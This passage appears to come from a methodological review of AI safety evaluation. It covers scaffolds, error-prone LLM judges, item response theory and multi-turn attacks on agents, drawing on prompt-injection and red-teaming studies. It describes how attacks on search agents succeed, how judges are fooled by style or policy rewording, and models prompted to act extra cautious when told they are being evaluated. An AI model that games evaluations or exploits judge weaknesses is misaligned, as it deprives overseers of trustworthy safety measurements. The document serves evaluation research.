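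Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model can alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into smaller ones, sends each to a separate call of the model and combines the answers. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored evaluations.

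The average safety score was 75.9% for direct answers, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. With map-reduce it was 68.6%, which is 7.3 points lower than for direct answers (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software, which is a conflict of interest, but the drop was still 5.6 points with that model excluded.

Much of the loss probably occurred because map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split multiple-choice questions into smaller ones. In a sample of 150 runs, half of the original questions contained option markers, but at most 4% of the inputs to any later worker call did. Gringras gave the options back to every worker on 200 bias and truthfulness questions, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. The models themselves had not become more biased or less truthful, but anyone who deployed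 them this way would still get the worse answers.

The other two scaffolds had larger effects than their averages suggest. With the critic, the models scored 4.1 points higher on truthfulness, but their accuracy on bias questions where the passage contained the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

Models also moved in opposite directions on the same questions. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy benchmark and Llama 4 gained 18.8, while the average over all models barely changed. Gringras calculates that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% understates how much scaffolds matter because it covers only the effect a scaffold has on all models alike. The opposite changes in Opus and Llama are counted separately, as an interaction between scaffold and model.

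In a separate experiment, five of the models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words, giving 4,400 answers in total. The table gives the average scores on the three safety benchmarks and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
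| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The question format moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended answers. Some of this could come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of scoring.

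Gringras also estimated how reliably a single composite score over the four benchmarks would separate the models, and got G = 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That range runs from useless for ranking models to quite good. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to base a release decision on the composite, but it does not show that the composite is unreliable. Quoting 0.251 without the interval would greatly overstate what the study found. The estimate also applies only to this mix of benchmarks, so protection rates against prompt injection could be more or less reliable.

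Some evidence suggests that scaffolds matter under attack too. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answer questions by searching the web. In each of 300 cases, the researchers added one unreliable page to the real search results and checked whether the agent passed on the page's harmful content. The cases included prompt injection, misinformation and hidden advertising.

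With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time in a scaffold that searched once and answered. The rate was 77.8% when the model could choose to search up to three times, and 57.4% in a "deep research" scaffold that broke the question into parts and ran several rounds of searches.

When Dong and colleagues forced the model to run nine searches in each scaffold, the attack succeeded 36.7% of the time with simple tool calling and 46.2% with deep research. Tool calling also had the lower rate with three and six forced searches. Deep research looked safer only in the comparison without forced searches, where the model using tool calling often stopped searching early. A developer who read only that comparison might switch to the more complicated scaffold when more searches would have worked better.

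### Why more tasks may not help

When a leaderboard seems unreliable, the obvious remedy is to add tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how much this would achieve. They analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks, mostly from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents on work such as coding, web browsing and reproducing scientific results. These are tests of ability, not safety, but the formula is the same for both. With t tasks and s scaffolds, it is

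G = σ²(model) / [ σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/t + σ²(model × scaffold)/s + σ²(rest)/(t·s) ]

Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the third, so even with unlimited tasks, G cannot exceed σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)/s].

On the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, G for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. G was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, where unlimited extra tasks would raise it only to 0.153. By the same formula, reaching 0.75 on that benchmark would take about 17 times as many scaffolds, however many tasks it had.

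Rankings are much more reliable when they compare finished agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that G for these rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994. A good match between model and scaffold counts as a real advantage here, because the aim is to find which agent does better, not why. A company choosing between two agent products can therefore learn a lot from testing each in its own scaffold. The same results could be poor evidence that one underlying model is better than the other, though people often read them that way.

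Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks can help more than adding tasks to one. Hardy and colleagues project that G for ranking models on agent work in general would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. They estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a G of 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with over $47,000 for the full set.

These estimates come from only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.577.

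G also depends on which models are compared. If they are all about equally good, the variance between models is small and G is low, even on a well-made test. Protection rates could easily have this problem, since several leading models now score close to 100% against fixed attacks. A low G would then mean that the test can't tell those models apart, but it might still distinguish them from much weaker ones.

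### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge is a facet as well. Judges make two kinds of error: they miss some successful attacks, and they raise false alarms about harmless runs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuccessful ones that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the attack success rate that an evaluator will observe on average:

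observed ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 2% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of successful attacks (TPR 0.90) and 3% of failed ones (FPR 0.03). The observed attack success rate (ASR) is then 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.0294, or about 4.7%. A judge that looks fairly accurate has more than doubled the observed ASR, and 62% of the failures it reports are false alarms. An agent that resisted every attack would still get an observed ASR of 3%.

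False alarms also make progress look smaller. If the developer halves the true ASR from 2% to 1%, the observed figure only falls from 4.7% to 3.9%. When attacks succeed often, missed attacks outnumber false alarms, so the observed figure is too low. With this judge, that happens above a true ASR of 23%. At a true ASR of 50%, the observed figure is 46.5%.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

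true ASR = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This formula is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. Suppose people check 200 harmless runs and find that the judge flagged six of them. The estimated FPR is then 3%, with a Wilson interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. At the lower end, an observed ASR of 4.7% corresponds to a true ASR of 3.8%. At the upper end, the formula gives a negative number, which means that even after 200 human checks, false alarms alone could account for every reported failure.

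Detailed grading rules can make false alarms more common. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) present a Microsoft tool that fails a conversation if it breaks any one of several criteria. They point out that if each of k criteria has an independent false positive rate α, the rate for the whole conversation is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. With ten criteria and an α of 0.5%, that is 4.9%. A developer who splits one broad rule into several narrow ones could therefore lower the agent's score even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

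### Changing the judge or its instructions

Fogliato and colleagues found that judges' errors often change how agents rank as well as their scores, because the errors vary by judge and agent. They had three models hold 120 conversations each with a simulated user who gave the models opportunities to deceive. The same three models then judged all the conversations. The table shows the percentage of conversations that each judge considered free of deception.

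| Model under test | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge, and Opus ranks first with either of the other two judges. GPT-5.5 and Opus therefore each rank themselves first, which may reflect self-preference bias, but three models are too few to establish that.

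The formula for G also works with judges in place of scaffolds. A standard analysis of variance on these nine scores gives a model variance of 29 and an interaction variance of 133. With one judge, G is 29/(29 + 133) = 0.18, and averaging all three judges raises it only to 0.40. Nine scores are too few to estimate these values precisely, but the interaction is too large to trust a ranking from a single judge on this test.

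Two judges can also give nearly the same score while flagging different conversations. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus scored GPT-5.5 at 82% and 80%, but they disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations. Of the 36 that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. Opus and Grok differed by 15 points on the same conversations. Random variation in the judge can't explain that gap, because five repeats with the GPT-5.5 judge all gave scores between 81% and 83%. Requiring clearer evidence before the GPT-5.5 judge flagged a conversation raised the score from about 80% under the loosest standard to over 90% under the strictest.

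The wording of a judge's instructions can change its verdict even when the standard stays the same. Many agent tests give the judge a written safety policy and a record of what the agent did. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote such a policy in several ways, and three annotators confirmed that each version meant the same as the original. The researchers measured the share of verdicts that changed, then subtracted the share that changed when the judge read the original policy again.

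With four small models as judges, the rewrites changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond that baseline. The 1.1% result, for GPT-5.4-mini, could be chance. The largest effect of any one kind of rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash, from changes in sentence structure such as reordering clauses. For the other three models, moving the policy's exceptions to the front had the largest effect, changing up to 9.1% of verdicts, for DeepSeek-V3.2. Human labels differed on half of the cases from the study's main benchmark, but the effect persisted on clear-cut cases alone.

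GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, did better: the rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than repeating the identical prompt did. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases under policies with the same meaning. Given the result for repeated prompts, these changes look more like randomness in the judge than sensitivity to wording.

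If a few per cent of verdicts changed, it would make little difference to an ASR of 50%, but it could affect an ASR of 2% more than the attacks do. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the score usually moves by less than the share of changed verdicts. But if new wording raised the FPR in the earlier example from 3% to 6%, the observed ASR would rise from 4.7% to 7.7%.

Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. A good judge should change its verdicts when the policy changes, but this means two evaluators can report very different results for the same runs if one has a stricter policy and neither publishes it. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary test cases, because the researchers deliberately included many borderline ones.

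The style of an answer can also mislead a judge. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye et al., 2026) changed the style around harmful replies without altering the replies themselves. This reversed up to 19.9% of the correct "unsafe" verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but at most 0.4% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. A grading prompt that focused only on content cut the 19.9% to 1.7%. The replies were single answers to a user, so the figures may not carry over to records of an agent's actions. An earlier study of safety judges, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025), found that style changes alone raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks made some judges miss every harmful answer.

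Missed harm of this kind distorts the observed ASR most when attacks succeed often. If the TPR in the earlier example fell from 0.90 to 0.72, the observed rate would drop from 46.5% to 37.5% for an agent with a true ASR of 50%, but only from 4.7% to 4.4% for the agent with a true ASR of 2%. The judge would still miss 28% of the second agent's few real failures, up from 10%, and those are the failures a developer most needs to find.

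### Checking the environment instead

A program that inspects the environment avoids most of these problems. AgentDojo's checks look for a transfer to the attacker's account, so the agent's description of what it did doesn't affect the result. Ho's penetration tests similarly used a program that tested every 20 seconds whether the system still worked for an ordinary user and, at the water plant, whether chemical levels were safe. Other programs counted exposed personal records and dangerous changes to the plant's controls.

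These checks caught harm that a list of the agent's findings would have left out. Claude Haiku found 15 of the 21 known weaknesses, more than any other model, but the water plant passed only 17% of its checks while Claude Haiku worked on it.

Writing the checks still involves choices. Ho's program counted 21,619 exposures of personal records by GPT-5.1 Codex Mini on the business website, but it counted a record again each time the agent requested it, so the number of people affected may be far lower. Programs can also contain bugs. Gringras found that an error in the code for reading answers had created a false gap of 48 points on a test of factual recall. But such an error is repeatable, and once someone finds it, they can correct every score. Mistakes by a language model judge are harder to trace, and a new version may make different ones.

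Some harms leave nothing in the environment to check. If a search agent repeats misinformation, the only evidence is its answer, so Dong and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers. The model agreed with human reviewers more than 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish attack success rates of 57.4% and 90.5%, but would not be for an agent that fails 2% of the time, because the judge's disagreements with reviewers could outnumber the failures.

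## Attack difficulty and item response theory

An agent that resists 95% of weak attacks may be less secure than one that resists 60% of strong ones, so a protection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the attacks were. Exam scores have the same problem, since 19 out of 20 shows much less ability if the questions were easy. Examiners address this with item response theory (IRT), which uses many test-takers' answers to estimate both each person's ability and each question's difficulty. The GRE and GMAT, two graduate admission tests, use it.

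IRT also gives a formula for how far an agent's protection rate falls when every attack becomes slightly harder to resist. The fall depends partly on how sharply the attacks separate strong agents from weak ones, which a single percentage doesn't show.

### The two-parameter model

In the most common version of IRT, the two-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

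Stanford AIMS Lab applies this to attacks by treating each attack as a question that the agent answers correctly by resisting it. Then θ is the agent's ability to resist attacks, b is the attack's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

An agent whose ability equals the attack's difficulty resists it half the time. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of resisting by eᵃ, which is 2.7 when a = 1 and 55 when a = 4. When a = 4, agents with ability a little below the attack's difficulty therefore nearly always fall for it, and agents a little above nearly always resist.

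Ability and difficulty share a scale that has no natural unit. Researchers usually set the unit by assuming that ability has a standard deviation of 1 among the models they tested. One unit of difficulty is then about one standard deviation of ability in that group, and its size would differ in a study of other models.

Some attacks reveal more about an agent's ability than others. Fisher information measures how much:

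I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. An attack that the agent almost always resists adds very little information. With a = 1, reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes about 45 attacks that the agent resists half the time, 234 that it resists 95% of the time, or over 11,000 that it resists 99.9% of the time.

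Computerized adaptive testing shortens exams by matching questions to the test-taker. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the test-taker's ability and picks the unused question that gives the most information at that level. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied the method to language models, and Stanford AIMS Lab proposes using it to select attacks. Because the program picks attacks near the agent's limit, a strong agent and a weak one may both resist about half of the attacks they face. The result to report is therefore the estimated ability, not the percentage resisted. An adaptive test differs from an adaptive attack because the test picks from a bank of attacks whose difficulty is already known, while an adaptive attacker writes new ones to beat the agent.

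IRT can also compare agents that faced different attacks. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products, some of which faced mostly easy attacks. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while ranking them by IRT matched it perfectly. However, Kang generated the data from the two-parameter IRT model, so the simulation strongly favored IRT.

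### When every attack gets slightly harder

Suppose a benchmark has n attacks, and attack j has discrimination aⱼ and difficulty bⱼ. If every attack becomes harder by d, the expected protection rate is

S(d) = (1/n) Σ σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ − d)).

The slope of σ at any point is P(1 − P), and differentiating with respect to d brings out a factor of −aⱼ. For small d, this gives

S(d) ≈ S(0) − d · (1/n) Σ aⱼPⱼ(1 − Pⱼ).

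To first order, the protection rate falls by d times the average of aP(1 − P).

Suppose agents C and D each score 95%, but agent C faced attacks with a = 1 and agent D faced attacks with a = 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the attacks in each test are equally difficult, and both tests use the same scale. A 95% chance of resisting means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so a(θ − b) = 2.94 for both agents. Agent C's ability is therefore 2.94 units above the difficulty of its attacks, while agent D's is only 0.74 units above.

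| Added difficulty | Agent C (a = 1) | Agent D (a = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 0.6% |

One unit of added difficulty lowers P by 7.5 points for agent C and 69.2 points for agent D, while the first-order formula predicts losses of only 4.75 and 19 points. The formula works well for a shift of 0.1, but the curve gets steeper as P falls towards 50%, so for agents near the ceiling it badly underestimates the effect of larger shifts. For example, an agent with a = 4 that resists 99.9% of attacks has an initial slope of only 0.4 points per unit, but one unit lowers its P to 94.8% and a second lowers it to 25.1%.

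The benchmark cannot distinguish agents C and D because a score of 95% determines only the product a(θ − b). A wide margin (θ − b) over attacks with low discrimination (a) gives the same score as a narrow margin over attacks with high discrimination. Adding more attacks of the same kind improves the estimate of the score but doesn't separate the two factors.

An evaluator who repeats the tests can tell apart agents A and B from the section on sampling error, but not C and D. A and B also react differently to a tiny shift. Agent A's score doesn't change, because its results never vary and P(1 − P) is therefore 0 on every attack, while agent B's score initially falls by 4.75a points per unit of shift.

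Evaluators can estimate *a* by running the same attacks on agents of different abilities. If they already know how difficult several groups of attacks are, they can instead run one agent on all the groups and measure how quickly its score falls as difficulty rises. A saturated benchmark supports neither method, because its attacks are all so easy that the leading agents resist nearly all of them.

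In this model, discrimination is a property of the attack. If C and D had the same ability and faced the same attacks, the model would predict the same fall for both. A score of 95% on one benchmark is therefore not necessarily equivalent to 95% on another. Two agents with equal scores on the same attacks can differ in fragility only if resistance depends on more than a single ability.

The values 1 and 4 are plausible. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found a median discrimination of 2.3 for the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If attacks had the same discrimination, one extra unit of difficulty would lower an agent from 95% to about 66%. But coding tasks may be a poor guide to attacks, and we can't tell from the model alone how many units of difficulty an extra turn or a better-written message adds.

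### Two fits to safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and give truthful answers. Within every benchmark, item discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten.

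The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of underlying traits. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The number of factors is uncertain, because some statistical criteria favoured two, but the evidence against a single factor was strong.

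One reason is that some safety benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, so averaging the two scores partly cancels them out. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging all eight benchmarks, 25 random items recovered the full ranking with a correlation of 0.82, up from 0.65. The reversed average is easier to measure, but it reflects what most people want from a safe model less well because it gives models credit for needless refusals.

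On models held out of the fit, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score on HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard and a third benchmark with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. These short tests used 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks. The advantage over random selection shrank as tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

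The fitted model can also flag suspicious patterns of answers. A pupil who fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones may have cheated, even if the total mark looks normal. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable such a pattern is for someone of the estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on language models by telling some of them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made them look safer than usual. When the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, the statistic flagged 28 of 31 runs. When it applied to every item, the statistic flagged only 11 of 31, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these uniform cases. The threshold also flagged 10% of normal models. A model trained to hide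 its behaviour would probably be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

All of this concerns fixed chat prompts, with one answer per item at temperature zero and no attacker who reacts to the model. Here, P describes how often models of a given ability pass an item. An attacker with several attempts needs to know how likely the same model is to fail if asked again, which P doesn't measure.

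Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the same item response model to six safety benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 AI models. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 were enough to rank ten held-out models with an average correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. The reduction in items was at least 80% on most of the other benchmarks. On HarmBench, random items ranked the models as well as adaptive ones did, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear advantage for adaptive selection there. The two studies used different models, and one measured errors in scores while the other compared rankings, so neither result will necessarily hold for a new set of models.

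Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT can separate models at the ceiling. On Anthropic's 2022 collection of 1,000 red-team prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The gap between the ends of that range is real, since a score of 95.7% means 43 failures and 99.9% means one. The order near the top is much less certain, because IRT spreads out the high scores without adding evidence about the models. If all 1,000 items had a = 1 and the same difficulty, a model with one failure would have an estimated ability 6.9 units above that difficulty, with a standard error of about 1. A second failure would reduce the 6.9 to 6.2.

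### Few fits to attacks on agents

Researchers have fitted IRT to agents several times, but almost always to measure skill. Bulut analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified and divided each agent's ability into parts for the model, the scaffold and their pairing, much as in generalizability theory. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate them, the model accounted for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%, all with wide intervals. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) makes a similar division on coding benchmarks.

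These fits may be too imprecise to predict protection rates. When Bulut predicted scores for new pairings of models and scaffolds that had each appeared in other pairings, the average error was 7.4 points. Averaging the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points. Errors of seven points are tolerable for coding agents whose scores range from near 0% to 79%, but they would exceed the difference between an agent that resists 95% of attacks and one that resists 99%.

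*CWE-bench* (2026), which is closer to security, fits the Rasch model, a simpler model in which every task has the same discrimination, to current agents' results on 250 software-defense tasks. An estimated 66 of the tasks were harder than the strongest agent's ability, so the benchmark can still separate leading agents. If the best agents resist every attack in a benchmark, it has no such tasks and can't separate them. However, skill at defending software is different from resistance to attacks on the agent itself.

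No one appears to have published fitted difficulties and discriminations for prompt injection, though the data for a rough attempt exist. A public table of results on AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, covers 29 agents and 1,081 items, with 74% of the cells filled. Several of the agents are the same model with different defences, which leaves 22 distinct models, all now old. The items also mix ordinary tasks with attacked ones, so a single fitted ability would combine competence at the tasks with resistance to the attacks.

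*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether attacks on agents have a consistent order of difficulty. It describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, after which the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. This is roughly what a single scale of difficulty predicts, although participants could adapt successful attacks to other models, which may have made attacks transfer more easily.

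### Testing the assumptions

The two-parameter model assumes that one trait explains resistance, that results are independent once ability is known, that each attack's parameters stay fixed, and that enough test-takers have faced each attack to estimate its parameters. A fixed benchmark lets researchers test each assumption at least partly, but all four become hard to satisfy when someone writes attacks live against the agent.

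The factor analysis is evidence against a single trait in chat safety. For agents the evidence is mixed. Jain and colleagues saved successful sequences of attacks written live against three models and replayed them on all three. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, so on a single scale an attack strong enough to beat Opus should usually beat Gemini too. The published totals imply that at most 12 of the 36 replays of Opus sequences on Gemini succeeded. Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses in different scenarios. This evidence is limited because only 12 sequences came from Opus, but it suggests that the orderly pattern in the competition doesn't hold for every kind of attack. A live attacker also has good reason to look for the agent's greatest weakness, which an average ability can hide.

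Independence holds fairly well on ordinary question sets. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checks whether results on pairs of items remain correlated after accounting for ability. On the HellaSwag benchmark, only about 1% of pairs exceeded a common warning threshold. Independence seems to hold less well across repeated runs. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tools that search for security flaws, the plain Rasch model fitted much less well than a version that lets repeated results vary more than independent trials would. Similarly, an agent that falls for an attack once may be more likely to fall for it again than its ability and the attack's difficulty imply.

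Attempts in a live attack are not independent, because the attacker learns from earlier ones. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, an attacker that could see its past attempts and the agent's replies won 13 of 36 contests. With the same limit of 15 attempts but without that history, it won none.

Whether parameters stay fixed depends on the kind of test. *CurveShift* (2026) finds that, on coding problems, a general rise in ability explains most of the apparent shift of progress towards harder problems, with little sign that the problems' relative difficulty changed. The relative difficulty of attacks is more likely to change, because developers train models to resist known ones. New models can then resist an old attack easily without being any better at resisting unfamiliar ones. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that fitted parameters are specific to the models in the study, and Fonseca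 Rivera and colleagues add in a blog post on *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that future models will need a fresh calibration.

An attack written live has no existing difficulty estimate, and replaying it afterwards only partly solves this. When Jain and colleagues replayed attack sequences, they worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they were written for, but in only 11.8% on other models. Much of an attack's strength apparently came from its fit to one target. A difficulty estimated from other agents' results would therefore greatly understate the attack's strength against the agent it was written for.

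The most practical obstacle is the shortage of test-takers. Adding attacks improves the estimates of the agents' abilities, but *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) shows in simulations that it does little for the estimates of difficulty and discrimination. Improving those estimates requires more models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional minimum of 200 test-takers for a stable two-parameter fit. Its own fit with 15 models failed to converge and produced ability estimates from −15.9 to 11.1.

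Agent attack datasets have closer to 15 models than 200. The competition had 13, and *INFUSE* (2026), a large prompt injection benchmark, has only 19, despite its 41,824 attacked runs. Models are also less varied than a class of pupils. The 1,000 public leaderboard models used in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reduce to 50 combinations of model family and size.

The sensitivity formula depends most on discrimination, which is also the parameter estimated least reliably from small samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each separately. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half had only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%, so the steepest items still looked considerably steeper than they were.

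The Rasch model avoids the problem by assuming equal discrimination, and this often makes little difference to rankings. In Bulut's data, ability estimates from the two models had a correlation of 0.995. But a Rasch fit can't show whether one set of attacks is steeper than another, so it would treat agents C and D as equally fragile. An attack written live has usually been tried on only one agent, which isn't enough to estimate its discrimination under any model.

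### More than one trait

The usual reply to the evidence against a single trait is to give each agent several abilities. With two, the model becomes

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − c),

where a₁ and a₂ show how much the item depends on each ability, and c sets how hard it is overall. Stanford AIMS Lab uses ordinary competence and resistance to attack as the two abilities. Its textbook simulation shows how a combined score can hide poor resistance behind strong competence, but the data are invented, so it can't show how closely the two go together in real agents.

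The same idea can separate kinds of attack, and so account for two agents that have equal scores on the same benchmark but differ in fragility. Suppose 90 of 100 attacks try to redirect the agent and 10 try to extract a secret. One agent resists 99% of the first kind and 59% of the second, while another resists 95% of both, so each scores 95% overall. If the attacker switches entirely to extracting secrets, the first agent's score drops to 59% while the second's stays at 95%. A model that gives each agent a separate ability for each kind of attack can represent this difference, if the benchmark includes enough attacks of each kind to measure both abilities.

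Adding abilities makes the shortage of test-takers worse. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted several abilities directly to the items, the largest version had up to about 25,000 parameters and only 134 models to estimate them from. Extra abilities also don't make successive attempts independent or stop old attacks from becoming easier for newly trained models to resist. If an attacker finds a new kind of weakness, the agent's scores on the known kinds may not help much in predicting how it will do on the new one.

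Another option is to replace the attack's fixed difficulty with the attacker's ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) models the attack success rate, y, when one language model attacks another:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = w × (attacker's capability − target's capability) + constant, plus random error.

This formula resembles an item response curve and doesn't require knowing an attack's difficulty in advance. It can roughly predict what happens when a stronger model takes over the attack. But the capability gap is the same on an attacker's first attempt and its fifteenth, so the formula would need another term for what the attacker learns in between.

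## What one more adversarial turn changes

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, but a protection rate measured with one message per case doesn't cover later attempts. Suppose an agent refuses to issue a refund. The customer can argue with it in the same chat, paste the same request into a new chat, or open a new chat and reword the request to get around the agent's reason for refusing. These options differ in what the customer and the agent each carry over from the failed attempt.

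| Extra step | Agent remembers the failed try | Attacker makes use of the agent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| One more turn | yes | usually |
| One more plain attempt | no | no |
| One more informed attempt | no | yes |

Repeating a failed attack unchanged can work only because the agent acts partly at random. An attacker who sees how the agent responded can also adjust the next attempt. If both attempts are part of one conversation, the agent's input changes too, because the earlier messages stay in its prompt. The label "multi-turn" doesn't show which of these a test measured. *Adaptive Adversaries*, for example, uses the label in its subtitle, although the agents in its main experiment keep no memory between messages.

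### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of cases still protected after one step that fail at the next:

fₜ = (cases that fail at step t) / (cases still protected before step t)

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which measures how long chat models stick to a correct answer under pressure, uses the same quantity under its name in survival analysis, the hazard. The share of cases still protected after t steps is a product:

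S(t) = (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) ··· (1 − fₜ)

Here f₁ is the ordinary attack success rate at the first step.

Suppose an agent holds in 96 of 100 cases at the first turn, and a quarter of those then fail at the second, a flip rate of 25%. It holds through both turns in 72 cases, so S(2) = 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72. A second agent that holds in 90 cases and then fails in a tenth of them has 81 left, so it does better over two turns despite its lower first-turn score. Cutting the first agent's first-turn failures from four to one would raise its two-turn protection rate only from 72% to about 74%. The flip rate also needs its own confidence interval, which for 24 failures in 96 cases runs from about 17% to 35%.

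In *SayDo* (2026), an operator gives a model hazardous instructions and pushes back if it declines. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot in a closed loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last, it acted on the original instruction in 2 of 220 episodes and complied in 54 more after pushback. Its protection rate fell from 99% on the first instruction to 75% once pushback was included.

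Flip rates often fall as a conversation goes on because the weakest cases drop out first. If half the cases have a 50% chance of failing at every turn and the other half never fail, the flip rate among the remaining cases is 25% at the first turn, 17% at the second and 10% at the third, although no case has become safer.

An agent's failure rate on the first turn may not predict its rate on later turns. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested eight models, most of them small or old, without an attacker. At each of 20 steps, the models chose between a small reward now and a larger one later. They took the small reward at the first step in about 6% of runs. At a constant 6% per step, they would have waited to the end in only 28% of runs. They did so in more than 80%, because the rate at later steps averaged under 1%.

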